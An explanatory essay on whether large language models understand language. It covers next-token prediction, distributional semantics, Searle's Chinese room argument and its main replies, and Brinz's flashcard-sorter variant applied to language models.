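# Do large language models understand, and how much of their apparent understanding comes from human language?

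## What does a language model learn, and what could understanding mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then usually train it further so that it answers questions and carries out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and their answers read as if the model had understood the question. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether it has. The disagreement is older than the technology. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued, with a thought experiment about a man who shuffles Chinese symbols by rule, that running a program is not enough for understanding.

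A language model learns its rules from human writing, whereas Searle's man follows rules that someone wrote by hand. Some of what looks like the model's understanding may therefore belong to the people whose writing it learned from. To sort this out, we need a rough picture of what training does and some care with the word "understand".

### Predicting the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, though not always where a linguist would. It then replaces each token with a number, and the computer handles only numbers from then on. For example, one common type of tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

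Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". In their simplified version there are four candidates: "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During training the right answer is already in the text, since it is whatever the writer put next. The model's error on that one token, its loss, is

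loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the writer wrote "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms. If the writer wrote "that", it is −log 0.08, about 2.53. Complete confidence in the right token would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. They start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss, and makes that change. An adjustment that raised the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.60 would cut the loss on that token from 0.82 to 0.51. Training repeats this step over a great deal of text. The developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, used 11.2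 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code, according to the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the word that actually comes next.

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. If the text is the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" should be a likely next token. Once "Charles" is added, "Darwin" becomes the likely one.

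Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences with the last word missing. One mentions roses, dahlias and peonies, and the missing word is "flowers". Others require the square root of 4 or the name of the person who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. To get better at predicting such words, a model has to learn something about botany, arithmetic or English literature, or at least about how people write on those subjects. Much of the later argument is about the difference between learning a subject and learning how people write about it. Jurafsky and Martin also point out that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training text.

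Few people use a model straight from this stage. Developers go on to train it on instructions paired with good responses. They also ask people to compare answers. Developers then train a second model to predict those ratings and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers reward the model for answers that pass. Many of the strongest current models also take in images and sound, which software converts into tokens alongside the text. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore an incomplete description of the finished model, though it fairly describes the initial training.

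It is less clear how much these additions matter for meaning. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that training on human feedback mostly steers the output and changes the model's internal representation of language little, since earlier GPT models without such training already handled meaning in similar ways. This seems plausible for ratings of tone and helpfulness, but it does not obviously apply to training on images, or on tasks where answers can be checked against the world or at least by a proof checker.

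### The company that words keep

The distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics, is the usual explanation for why predicting words should teach anything about their meaning. It holds that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined a word's distribution as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs, and proposed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". In his example, as one collects more English sentences, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same places, apart from occasional sentences that contain both. "Lawyer" turns up in different places, because people rarely say that a lawyer has examined their eyes. Harris suggested testing this by removing "oculist" from a sentence and asking speakers what else could go there. A language model repeats a similar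 exercise trillions of times.

The British linguist J. R. Firth supplied the slogan in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

A small example shows how this becomes arithmetic. Suppose someone counts how often each of three words appears near "eat", "bun", "play" and "string" in a collection of text. The counts here are invented.

| | eat | bun | play | string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
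| hamburger | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| sandwich | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| violin | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that we can treat as an arrow in space. We compare two words by the angle between their arrows. The standard measure is cosine similarity. To calculate it, we multiply the two rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the total by the lengths of both arrows. With counts like these, the result runs from 0, for words that share no contexts, to 1, for words whose counts are in the same proportions across contexts.

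For "hamburger" and "sandwich", the products add up to 8×7 + 6×4 + 0×1 + 0×0 = 80. The "hamburger" arrow has a length of √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the "sandwich" arrow has a length of √66, or about 8.12. The similarity is 80 divided by 81.2, or about 0.98. For "hamburger" and "violin", the products add up to 8. The "violin" arrow has a length of about 9.27, so the similarity is about 0.09.

The table groups hamburgers with sandwiches and separates them from violins, although nothing in it states that any of them is food. The calculation doesn't use the meanings of the column headings. If we replaced "eat", "bun", "play" and "string" with the numbers 1 to 4, the similarities would stay exactly the same. The arithmetic captures a pattern of relations among words, and a reader who thinks of food when looking at the table is drawing on knowledge that the table doesn't contain.

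Researchers disagree about whether the patterns in which words occur together fully capture their meaning. Harris thought that the structure of form and the structure of meaning were similar in various respects but not identical, and that a word's meaning could not be fully defined from the words around it. Sahlgren argued in a 2008 article in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* that, on the assumptions of the distributional approach, representations built from these patterns are complete accounts of linguistic meaning. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette reread the approach's founders, Harris and Firth, and found two theories that diverge in many ways, one confined to linguistic form and the other open to a wider context. The difference matters for a model trained only on text, because it has access to the surrounding words but not to the physical settings in which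 people used them.

Modern models still use vectors, but the numbers in them are parameters that training sets to whatever helps prediction, rather than counts. Each token's vector typically has hundreds or thousands of entries, with no readable labels. In older systems of this kind, such as word2vec from 2013, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". But these systems gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverside or a place that keeps money. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that averaging the word vectors to represent a phrase also gave the same result for "a law book" and "a book law".

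In a current model, the vector for a token changes depending on the tokens before it. A mechanism called attention compares the token with the earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and mixes information from the heavily weighted ones into the token's vector. The network repeats this over many layers. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" occurred earlier. By the last layers, the vector carries what the model has drawn from the passage that is relevant to the next token, rather than representing a dictionary entry. It is an empirical question whether this ever amounts to a world model, meaning an internal representation whose parts correspond to the state of some situation.

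### Form, meaning and aboutness

The philosophical terms "syntax" and "semantics" recur throughout the debate. Syntax here covers the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, so it is broader than school grammar. Facts about form include that "hamburger" has nine letters and that it often follows "ate a". Semantics concerns what symbols mean. The statistical structure of language, meaning the regularities in which words occur together and in what order, appears to be a matter of form. The dispute is over how much meaning one can recover from it.

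Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it stands for. The word "hamburger" refers to actual hamburgers. Reference may be only part of meaning. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" refer to the same people, yet someone who knows only one of the words could learn something from being told that an oculist is an eye-doctor.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Despite the name, it has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A diner's thought that the hamburger is getting cold is about a hamburger, and so is the line on the menu that offers one. Philosophers often distinguish the two cases. The line on the menu has derived intentionality, since it is about hamburgers only because people write and read it that way. The diner's thought, on this view, has original intentionality, because it is about the hamburger without anyone else having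 to interpret it. One of the main questions about language models is whether their internal states are more like the words on the menu or the diner's thought.

Grounding is whatever connects words or internal states to the things they are about. For the diner, it presumably includes having seen, held and eaten hamburgers. The definition leaves open whether grounding always requires such direct experience. Most people can talk about quarks or Napoleon without having observed either, so at least some grounding must depend on other people.

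### Four senses of understanding

In a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, about half agreed that a model with only text to learn from could understand language in some non-trivial sense, van Duijn and colleagues report. An even split among specialists suggests that they may not all have had the same question in mind. There are at least four things that people mean when they say that someone understands language:

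- using it competently, for instance by replying sensibly, translating, and drawing the inferences that a listener would draw
- grasping how words relate to one another, such as that a hamburger is a kind of food and usually comes in a bun
- grasping what the words refer to
- consciously grasping a meaning, so that there is some experience of taking it in

Understanding the sentence "Maria dropped her hamburger on the beach, and the gulls finished it" could mean several things. A competent user of English can say who ate what and recognizes "Is she still hungry?" as a reasonable question. Someone who grasps the relations among the words can explain that "finished" means "ate" here, and would not expect gulls to finish a violin in that sense. Grasping the reference means being somehow in touch with the birds and the food that the sentence is about. A reader may also have the experience of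 understanding, perhaps picturing the scene and feeling a little sympathy for Maria.

A healthy adult usually has all of this together, which is why one word covers it. But some parts can be present without others. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a reply to every possible remark, all written in advance by a large team. It could discuss Maria's lunch competently by looking up each answer, with no working grasp of how "hamburger" relates to "gull" or to anything else. The table of counts above captures a small part of the relations among words, but it cannot hold a conversation or help anyone pick out the hamburger on a tray. A toddler who points at the tray and says "burger" has the right object but could not follow the sentence. Experience can be missing too, since most people have replied correctly to a remark while thinking about something else.

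*What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) draws a different distinction, between shallow understanding, which is knowing how people talk about things, and deep understanding, which involves building a mental model of the situation described. Casto and colleagues assign the two to different parts of the human brain. The brain's language areas respond about as strongly to well-formed nonsense ("Colorless green ideas sleep furiously") as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog, and people with severe damage to those areas can still reason about the world. They argue that the language areas must therefore pass information to other regions that model minds, objects and places. They offer early language models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of a system with only shallow understanding. Fluency and comprehension can be separate in people too,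 but the proposal is a hypothesis about brains. It does not show that a single network trained on text could not also build models of situations.

A language model's training objective does not settle whether the model understands. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for arguments such as "the system only predicts tokens, so it cannot understand". A piano can produce harmony even though it can be described as hammers striking strings. A low-level description rules out a capacity only if someone shows that nothing fitting the description could have it. A good test score does not establish understanding either, because it does not reveal how the system produced its answers.

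The four senses also call for different kinds of evidence. Competent use is the easiest to test, though a single result proves little, because a child can fail over how the examiner worded the question and a model can pass because the answers were in its training text. To study the relations among words, researchers can compare a model's vectors with human judgements or known facts. Reference is harder to test because researchers must first say what makes a word refer to anything, and philosophers disagree about that for people as well as machines. Consciousness has no agreed measure, as van Duijn and colleagues observe, so anyone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience cannot expect test scores to settle whether a model understands.

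## What does Searle's Chinese room argue, and could the whole room understand?

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories, and some artificial intelligence researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against this claim and the more general view behind it, which he called "strong AI". Strong AI holds that a computer with the right program really has a mind, and that the program explains how human minds work. Searle did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He used Schank's programs as his example because he knew them best, but he meant the argument to apply to any program.

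### From a restaurant to a locked room

In one of Searle's sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying or leaving a tip. In another, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no in the first case and yes in the second, although neither story mentions eating. Schank's programs could give the same answers because their programmers had supplied a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

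Searle then imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room, knowing so little Chinese that he could not tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another and for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the symbols he returns "answers", and the English rules "the program". Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's.

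He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. A reader outside would find both sets of answers equally good. But he knows the English stories are about hamburgers, whereas in Chinese he is only matching shapes. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since his own French is worse than his English and his German is worse still. But he thinks the computer understands nothing at all, like his car and his adding machine.

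Part of this dispute is about what "understand" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank explained in 1978 that he meant his program could build a linked causal chain of concepts representing what happened in a story. That is close to grasping how words relate to one another. Searle was asking whether anything in the machine grasps what "hamburger" refers to, and a program could relate words to one another without grasping what they refer to. By 2015 Schank himself was saying that no computer understands what people tell it.

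### The narrow argument and the wider one

The thought experiment gives Searle a short argument against strong AI. It is a reductio ad absurdum, which means that it assumes the opposing view and derives something false from it. In the encyclopedia's version it has three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
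2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The room is meant to support the claim about Searle. The argument's first step is ambiguous, because "anything that runs it" could mean the man alone or the man together with his rulebook and papers. Schank was also unclear about what understands. The title of his 1978 paper attributes understanding to the computer, while the text attributes it to the program.

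Four years later Searle gave a more general argument in a BBC radio lecture. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, draws on three premises:

1. Programs are purely syntactic. Nothing defines a program except formal rules for handling symbols.
2. Minds have semantics. A thought about Kansas City is about Kansas City, whatever symbols it comes in.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

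Searle concluded that no program is enough by itself to give a system a mind. He accepted that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines, and he said an artificial machine could think too if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. But he denied that running a program could supply those powers.

The room bears on the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because the man has all the syntax a computer could have and still has no semantics. In the lecture, however, Searle calls this premise a conceptual truth and describes the story as a reminder of something everyone already knew. The argument faces different objections depending on whether the story is evidence or only a reminder. If it is evidence, it covers only the man, and someone still has to show that the same holds for everything else in the room. If the premise is true by definition, the argument doesn't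 need the man, but the definition covers only syntax in the abstract, and a running computer is a physical machine in which some states cause others.

The philosopher David Chalmers made this last point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. Searle had given a partial answer in 1980, arguing that because the same program could be run by water pipes or by an English speaker, strong AI cannot appeal to physical properties that one machine has and another lacks. But all machines that run a given program share a physical pattern of causes and effects, and many of his opponents think this pattern is what gives a system a mind.

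### Whose intentionality?

Near the end of the 1980 paper, Searle argues that whatever intentionality computers seem to have lies "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" and the computer prints "4", it is the user who takes the "4" to stand for a number. Searle thinks people talk about machines as if they had minds because tools are extensions of human purposes. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but this doesn't show that the door knows anything. In the terms introduced earlier, the computer's output has derived intentionality, like the line on a menu.

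This description fits Schank's programs fairly well. Programmers wrote the restaurant script by hand, so it contained only what they had thought to include about tips and burned food. The program's output was a sentence or two long and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could rarely surprise its programmers.

The developers of a language model, by contrast, do not write down what diners do with burned hamburgers. The model learns this from reviews, novels and complaints by people who did not program it and, in most cases, did not expect it to exist. Searle left these writers out of his remark because in 1980 he had no need to mention them. If he is right that the apparent meaning in a computer always comes from human minds, then much of the apparent meaning in a language model presumably comes from the minds of these writers.

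The people who wrote a model's training text meant what they wrote, but the model also produces sentences that nobody has written before. The user interprets such a sentence without having thought of it, and the developers may never see it. So it is not obvious whose mind is supposed to contain the sentence's meaning.

There is also some reason to doubt Searle's word "solely". Some of his critics think that what a thing is about depends on its causal connections with the world, regardless of how anyone interprets it. A photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of Turing even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows someone else. If the same is true of a computer's states, they could be about things without any programmer or user interpreting them.

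### The systems reply

The systems reply holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands even if he understands nothing. He is like a computer's central processor, and nobody had claimed that the processor understands by itself.

An older example makes it seem less strange that the whole room could understand. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in English for a person to carry out by hand. The person doesn't have to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stand for moves, yet someone outside the room could still have a good game of chess. If anything in the room is playing chess, it seems to be the person and the instructions together. But chess is an easier case than Chinese, because a player doesn't need to know what symbols refer to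 outside the game.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the stored symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors instead of in the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would still have no idea which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle argues that if the man does not understand Chinese, the system cannot either, since it is just a part of him. Searle says he is embarrassed to give even this answer, because he finds it so implausible that a man who knows no Chinese could understand it together with some bits of paper.

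He also considers the objection that the memorised program forms a subsystem which understands Chinese, while the man's English subsystem does not. He replies that the two have almost nothing in common. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, but whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute, so simply insisting that the system understands begs the question.

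Searle also objects that the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand things, because a stomach can be described as processing information too. This objection seems weaker to me than his other points.

 The defender of the systems reply claims only that running a program for fluent Chinese produces understanding, and a stomach does not run one.

### From the part to the whole

Searle's complaint that his opponents beg the question is fair, and some of them accept it. Copeland does in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, where he makes no claim that the system understands. He objects instead to Searle's inference from a statement about the man to one about the system, which nothing in the original story justifies. In Copeland's analogy, a cleaner called Bill has never sold pyjamas to Korea, but it does not follow that the company he works for has never sold any there.

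The memorising version closes this gap only by assuming that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland calls this the "Part-Of" principle and offers a counterexample. In it, researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain without harming his other faculties. The program proves theorems in a branch of logic, but the man cannot understand the formulas and proofs when he sees them on a screen. Part of him can therefore prove theorems that he cannot prove himself.

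Searle could reply that the man can now prove theorems, since his own brain is doing it. But Searle would then have to disregard the man's sincere denial that he can, and the Chinese room argument depends on treating such a denial as decisive. Copeland concludes that the original argument is invalid and that the memorising version is valid but rests on a false premise.

He makes the same objection to a later version of the argument, which Searle aimed at neural networks. In this version, the room becomes a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one or more parts of a network. None of them learns Chinese, but that leaves open whether the gym as a whole could. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out that no single neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

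### Two minds in one head

Block and the philosopher David Cole deny that the man becomes the system by memorising it. They think the result would be more like multiple personality, with one person in his head who speaks only English and another who speaks only Chinese. If someone asks the man in English whether he understands Chinese, he truthfully says no, but his answer is only about the English speaker.

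When Searle's paper first appeared, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and others suggested what philosophers call the virtual mind reply. Unlike the systems reply, which credits the room itself with understanding, it says that running the program might create a new agent distinct from both the man and the room, much as a games console can produce a character who is not the console. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ChatGPT as another example of such a virtual agent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out two minds existing at the same time in one physical system.

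Cole supports the reply by considering what the conversation would include. Schank's programs answered a few questions about other people in restaurants, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers would not describe Searle, and his memories and opinions would not affect them. So if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that someone is not Searle.

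Cole then imagines one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express different memories and beliefs from the Korean ones, and the speaker in each language denies knowing the other language. One mind cannot both know Korean and not know it, so there seem to be two minds, and neither can be identical with the single man or the single system that produces all the answers.

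The example shows that the man and the room may not be the only candidates for understanding. It is less convincing as evidence that the two speakers exist, because a novelist can write dialogue for two characters who know different things using only one mind. Cole himself concludes only that if there is understanding, it does not belong to the man. For language models, this means that someone who asks whether "the model" understands may have picked the wrong candidate, since a character that the model produces could be a better one.

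### Harnad and Penrose defend Searle

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's paper. He meant to write against it, but found the usual objections so poor that he rebutted them instead. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) restates the argument as one against computationalism, the theory that mental states are just computational states. On this theory, the hardware does not matter as long as something physical runs the program. So if one machine understands Chinese purely because it runs a certain program, every other system that runs it must understand Chinese too.

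Normally nobody can check directly whether another being has a mind, because nobody can become that being. Harnad thinks Searle can get around this, because if a mental state comes purely from running a program, a person can run the program and check whether they have that state. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". Searle runs the program for Chinese and finds that he doesn't understand Chinese.

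Defenders of two minds would say that a second mind in Searle's head could understand even if Searle himself does not. Computationalism implies that understanding exists wherever the program runs, but it does not obviously imply that whoever carries out the steps will share it. Harnad regards this reply as special pleading, because it requires that memorising many meaningless symbols could create a second conscious being in Searle's head without his noticing. Harnad concedes that Searle's argument is not a proof, since this remains possible, but he still considers Searle's conclusion the only plausible prediction from what we know.

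Harnad also concedes that the argument depends on understanding being conscious. Otherwise, the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it, just as people's fingers can sometimes dial a number they cannot recall. Harnad answers that exchanging letters for a lifetime without being able to read them is not what anyone means by understanding a language. He also thinks Searle claimed too much, because the room shows at most that understanding is not computation alone. Computation could still be part of it, and nothing follows about whether researchers have to study the brain to explain the rest.

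The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also relies on implausibility. He expands the gym to the size of India, with the country's inhabitants doing the processing, and finds it very hard to believe in a disembodied understanding that makes no difference to the consciousness of the people producing it. But Cole had already described a case that counts against this reasoning, in which each neuron in Cole's brain is conscious. Although the neurons produce a person who understands English by squirting chemicals at one another, they would find this just as implausible.

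### Robots and unreliable intuitions

Proponents of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means, and propose giving it a body with cameras and limbs. Searle responds by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and has only more shapes to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing symbols around inside a robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal connection to the world, so the example doesn't show that no such connection would work. In his 1984 lecture, Searle said that causal connections are irrelevant unless some mind represents them, which is close to assuming what Fodor denies.

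Other critics, including Block and Daniel Dennett, say Searle's whole case rests on intuition. The Churchlands compare Searle to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The man is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle makes a similar mistake by slowing the computation down until nobody would call it understanding. Maudlin disagrees that speed matters, and he seems to be right, because if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than us, that would not show that we had never understood our own languages.

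There is little reason to doubt the intuition that the man knows no Chinese. The charge of unreliability applies more to the intuition that a man, a rulebook and a heap of paper could not together form something that understands. Searle needs this second intuition once his critics distinguish the man from the system.

Searle's argument therefore falls short, because the man's ignorance alone does not show that nothing in the room understands. According to the systems reply, the whole room understands, but the only support for this is the quality of the answers, which is not enough to establish it. Copeland rejects Searle's argument but still believes that Schank's program understood nothing. The philosopher Andy Clark agrees about Schank's program but thinks Searle was wrong to extend the verdict to neural networks, whose structure is more flexible. Deciding which systems understand requires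 looking at how each one produces its answers and how it is connected to the things the answers are about.

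## Does the argument apply to a system that learned from human text?

Searle's man can carry out any program by hand, given enough time, and a language model is a program, so the argument may seem to apply to language models as it stands. But Searle had Schank's programs in mind, and language models differ from them in ways that his critics consider important. Training sets a model's rules, whereas programmers wrote the rules in Schank's programs. A model works on vectors instead of whole symbols. It computes replies that nobody stored in it, and many current models take in images as well as words.

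These differences matter only if intelligence depends on a system's inner workings as well as its answers. Block defended this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, arguing that two systems could respond alike to anything anyone might say to them, yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. He allowed that intelligent beings could work differently from us. If we had traded with Martians for years and enjoyed their films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent on learning that their minds used different mechanisms. But some mechanisms may be so crude that good answers from them are no evidence of intelligence. The question about each difference is whether it shows that language models use something less crude.

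### Symbols and vectors

In older AI programs, a single symbol such as ELEPHANT stands for a concept, and the program manipulates it as a unit. The program would run the same way if a programmer replaced ELEPHANT with APPLE throughout, so nothing in the symbol itself relates to elephants. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, thinks this is why Searle's argument is so tempting. People use "symbol" both for the items that a program manipulates and for the items that carry meaning. These are the same items in older programs, but they differ in most neural networks, where the computer manipulates single numbers that mean nothing separately and a pattern across many numbers represents the elephant. If someone swapped the patterns for elephants and dogs, the network would stop working properly.

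A language model's token numbers are as arbitrary as ELEPHANT, since a tokenizer could number its vocabulary in any order. Its vectors are not arbitrary in the same way, because the network uses their individual entries.

Chalmers also argues that Searle's premise about syntax is false as stated. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals it receives, regardless of what they are about, yet brains have thoughts about elephants. He suggests the narrower premise that manipulating symbols by rule cannot give those same symbols meaning. This would count against the symbol ELEPHANT having meaning, but it leaves open whether meaning could arise in higher-level patterns.

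In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) responds to the comparison with brains by accepting that a brain carries out programs, but says that it produces thoughts through its particular biochemistry. He argues that a computer simulation of that biochemistry would no more think than a simulated stomach would digest a pizza. Chalmers would say that the pattern of causes is what matters, so they still disagree about whether biology contributes something that the pattern leaves out.

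Even if Chalmers is right, he has shown only that Searle's argument does not apply to such networks. He does not claim to explain how their patterns come to mean anything, and he finds this equally mysterious in brains. If engineers reordered the entries of every vector in the same way and rearranged the parameters to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so the elephant pattern is not any particular list of numbers. Its relations to the other patterns would stay the same, which makes this look like a theory of meaning as conceptual role. Chalmers says that defenders of the older programs could appeal to such a theory too.

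Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, argued that a network turns one vector into another without following rules for symbols, so the Chinese room argument would not apply to it even if the argument were sound. Searle answered that one machine working step by step can do any computation that a network does in parallel, so the man in the room could do it too. This seems right, because a person with a pencil and enough time could do all of a language model's arithmetic. But Searle's reply does not answer Chalmers, whose point was about where in the system the meaning might be, not about the order of the steps.

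### Learned rules and pictures

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) uses an example to show what learning changes. A program whose programmers gave it three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds can draw a "red circle on the sea". It can produce only 27 pictures, and it can match the words to the options without any grasp of redness or the sea. A network that has learned from a large collection of pictures and text has no fixed list of options, and can draw a different red circle on a different sea each time.

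Havlík also recalls Searle's 1984 claim that a computer would need an enormous amount of geometrical calculation to recognise a face, whereas people do it at a glance, with no evidence that their brains calculate anything. Neural networks on ordinary computers now recognise faces without anyone programming the geometry. Havlík treats this as empirical evidence against the Chinese room argument, because it shows that some abilities Searle took to be biological are not.

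It does count against what Searle said about faces. But in the Chinese room argument, Searle grants that the program gives every answer a native speaker would, so the argument cannot fail because programs perform better than he expected. Neural networks also still do a great deal of calculation, though nobody had to work out the steps in advance.

The man in the room would not notice whether a machine had learned his rules or a programmer had written them. If engineers printed a trained model's parameters in a book, he would find the numbers as meaningless as Schank's rules. But some philosophers think that origin matters to meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske held that a state has genuine content only if natural selection or learning produced it in the right way. He regarded the apparent mental states of most machines as counterfeits, but his theory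 seems to allow exceptions for machines that learn. On this view, whether the system's states have genuine content depends on how they arose, which the man could not find out by reading the rulebook.

Anand Vaidya argued in 2024 that a language model can have symbol grounding if its training connects words with pictures (quoted in Johannes Brinz, *The Flashcard Sorter*, 2025). Searle's answer to the robot reply also applies here. Software turns each picture into numbers before the network receives it, so the man in the Chinese room would only have more numbers to process.

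If he received the photographs themselves, a photograph of a hamburger beside a Chinese word would probably teach him the word, because he can see and already knows what hamburgers are. He learns nothing partly because the pictures reach him in a format made for the network, so his failure is weak evidence about whether the network could connect words with pictures.

Chalmers points out another reason to doubt that cameras would satisfy Searle. Searle was interested in content that a mind has through its own internal properties. He thought his brain could have the same thoughts in a vat, with no hamburgers nearby. Connecting a model to the world cannot supply that kind of content. But someone can ask whether a model's words refer to anything without sharing Searle's notion of content, and the images are relevant to that question.

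### The flashcard sorter

Brinz answers the objections about vectors, learning and images with one story. A volunteer joins a university study to sort flashcards printed with pictograms. The researchers say they want to know how people from different backgrounds approach the task. On the first day the volunteer receives a stack of cards, a parcel of filled card boxes, and two rulebooks labelled MODEL and TRAINING.

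In the first phase of training, the volunteer takes all but one of the boxes out of the parcel. The MODEL book gives rules for filling a new box with cards, based on what is in the boxes taken out. The volunteer then compares the new box with the one left behind and follows the instructions in the TRAINING book to change the MODEL book's rules accordingly. The next day another parcel comes and the procedure starts again.

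In the second phase, the volunteer uses every box in the parcel, fills several new ones and sends those back. A single extra card now arrives each morning, replacing the box the volunteer previously used for comparison. The volunteer follows the TRAINING book to revise the MODEL book depending on that card. After this phase, the volunteer no longer needs the TRAINING book and just sorts cards by the MODEL rules and posts the results.

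The volunteer has been training and running a language model. Each box is the vector for a word, and each of its roughly 12,000 cards is one entry in that vector. A parcel is a prompt. The box left behind in the first phase is the word that came next in some text, and the extra card in the second phase is a person's rating of an answer. The MODEL book contains the parameters, and the TRAINING book is the algorithm that adjusts them.

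After a couple of months the police arrive. They accuse the volunteer of belonging to a terrorist organisation and of sending out detailed instructions for building bombs. The pictograms, they explain, are ancient Egyptian numerals. The volunteer protests that it was all meaningless card sorting, but the police have evidence:

- The answers are as good as a bomb-maker's.
- The boxes for "trigger" and "detonator" contain similar numbers, and the twelfth card in a box shows whether the word refers to a man or a woman.
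- The MODEL book is full of corrections in the volunteer's own handwriting, and the cards from the second phase came from people who knew about bombs.
- The volunteer changed the box for "trigger" to suit its context, so that it resembled "detonator" in one sentence and would have been closer to "stimulus" in another.
- Some of the training boxes encoded pictures of bombs and diagrams of circuits.

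Brinz takes these charges from papers that argue that language models understand. Each is about something the original room lacked. The volunteer works with vectors, has learned the rules from examples and feedback, and has processed images, but still has no idea how to build a bomb. Brinz concludes that carrying out the computation of an advanced language model is not enough for understanding.

He claims only that if Searle's argument works against the older programs, it works against language models too. He does not claim that the argument is sound. His version has all the problems of the original, including the systems reply. The volunteer is one part of an arrangement that also includes the books and the boxes, and nearly all the police evidence concerns those other parts.

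The volunteer's innocence can even support the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a giant robot that smashes Tokyo while Searle, shut in a room, unknowingly carries out its program. Searle would not be guilty, because he is not the one acting. Defenders of a separate mind can likewise argue that the volunteer's innocence in the flashcard case does not rule out another mind that is responsible.

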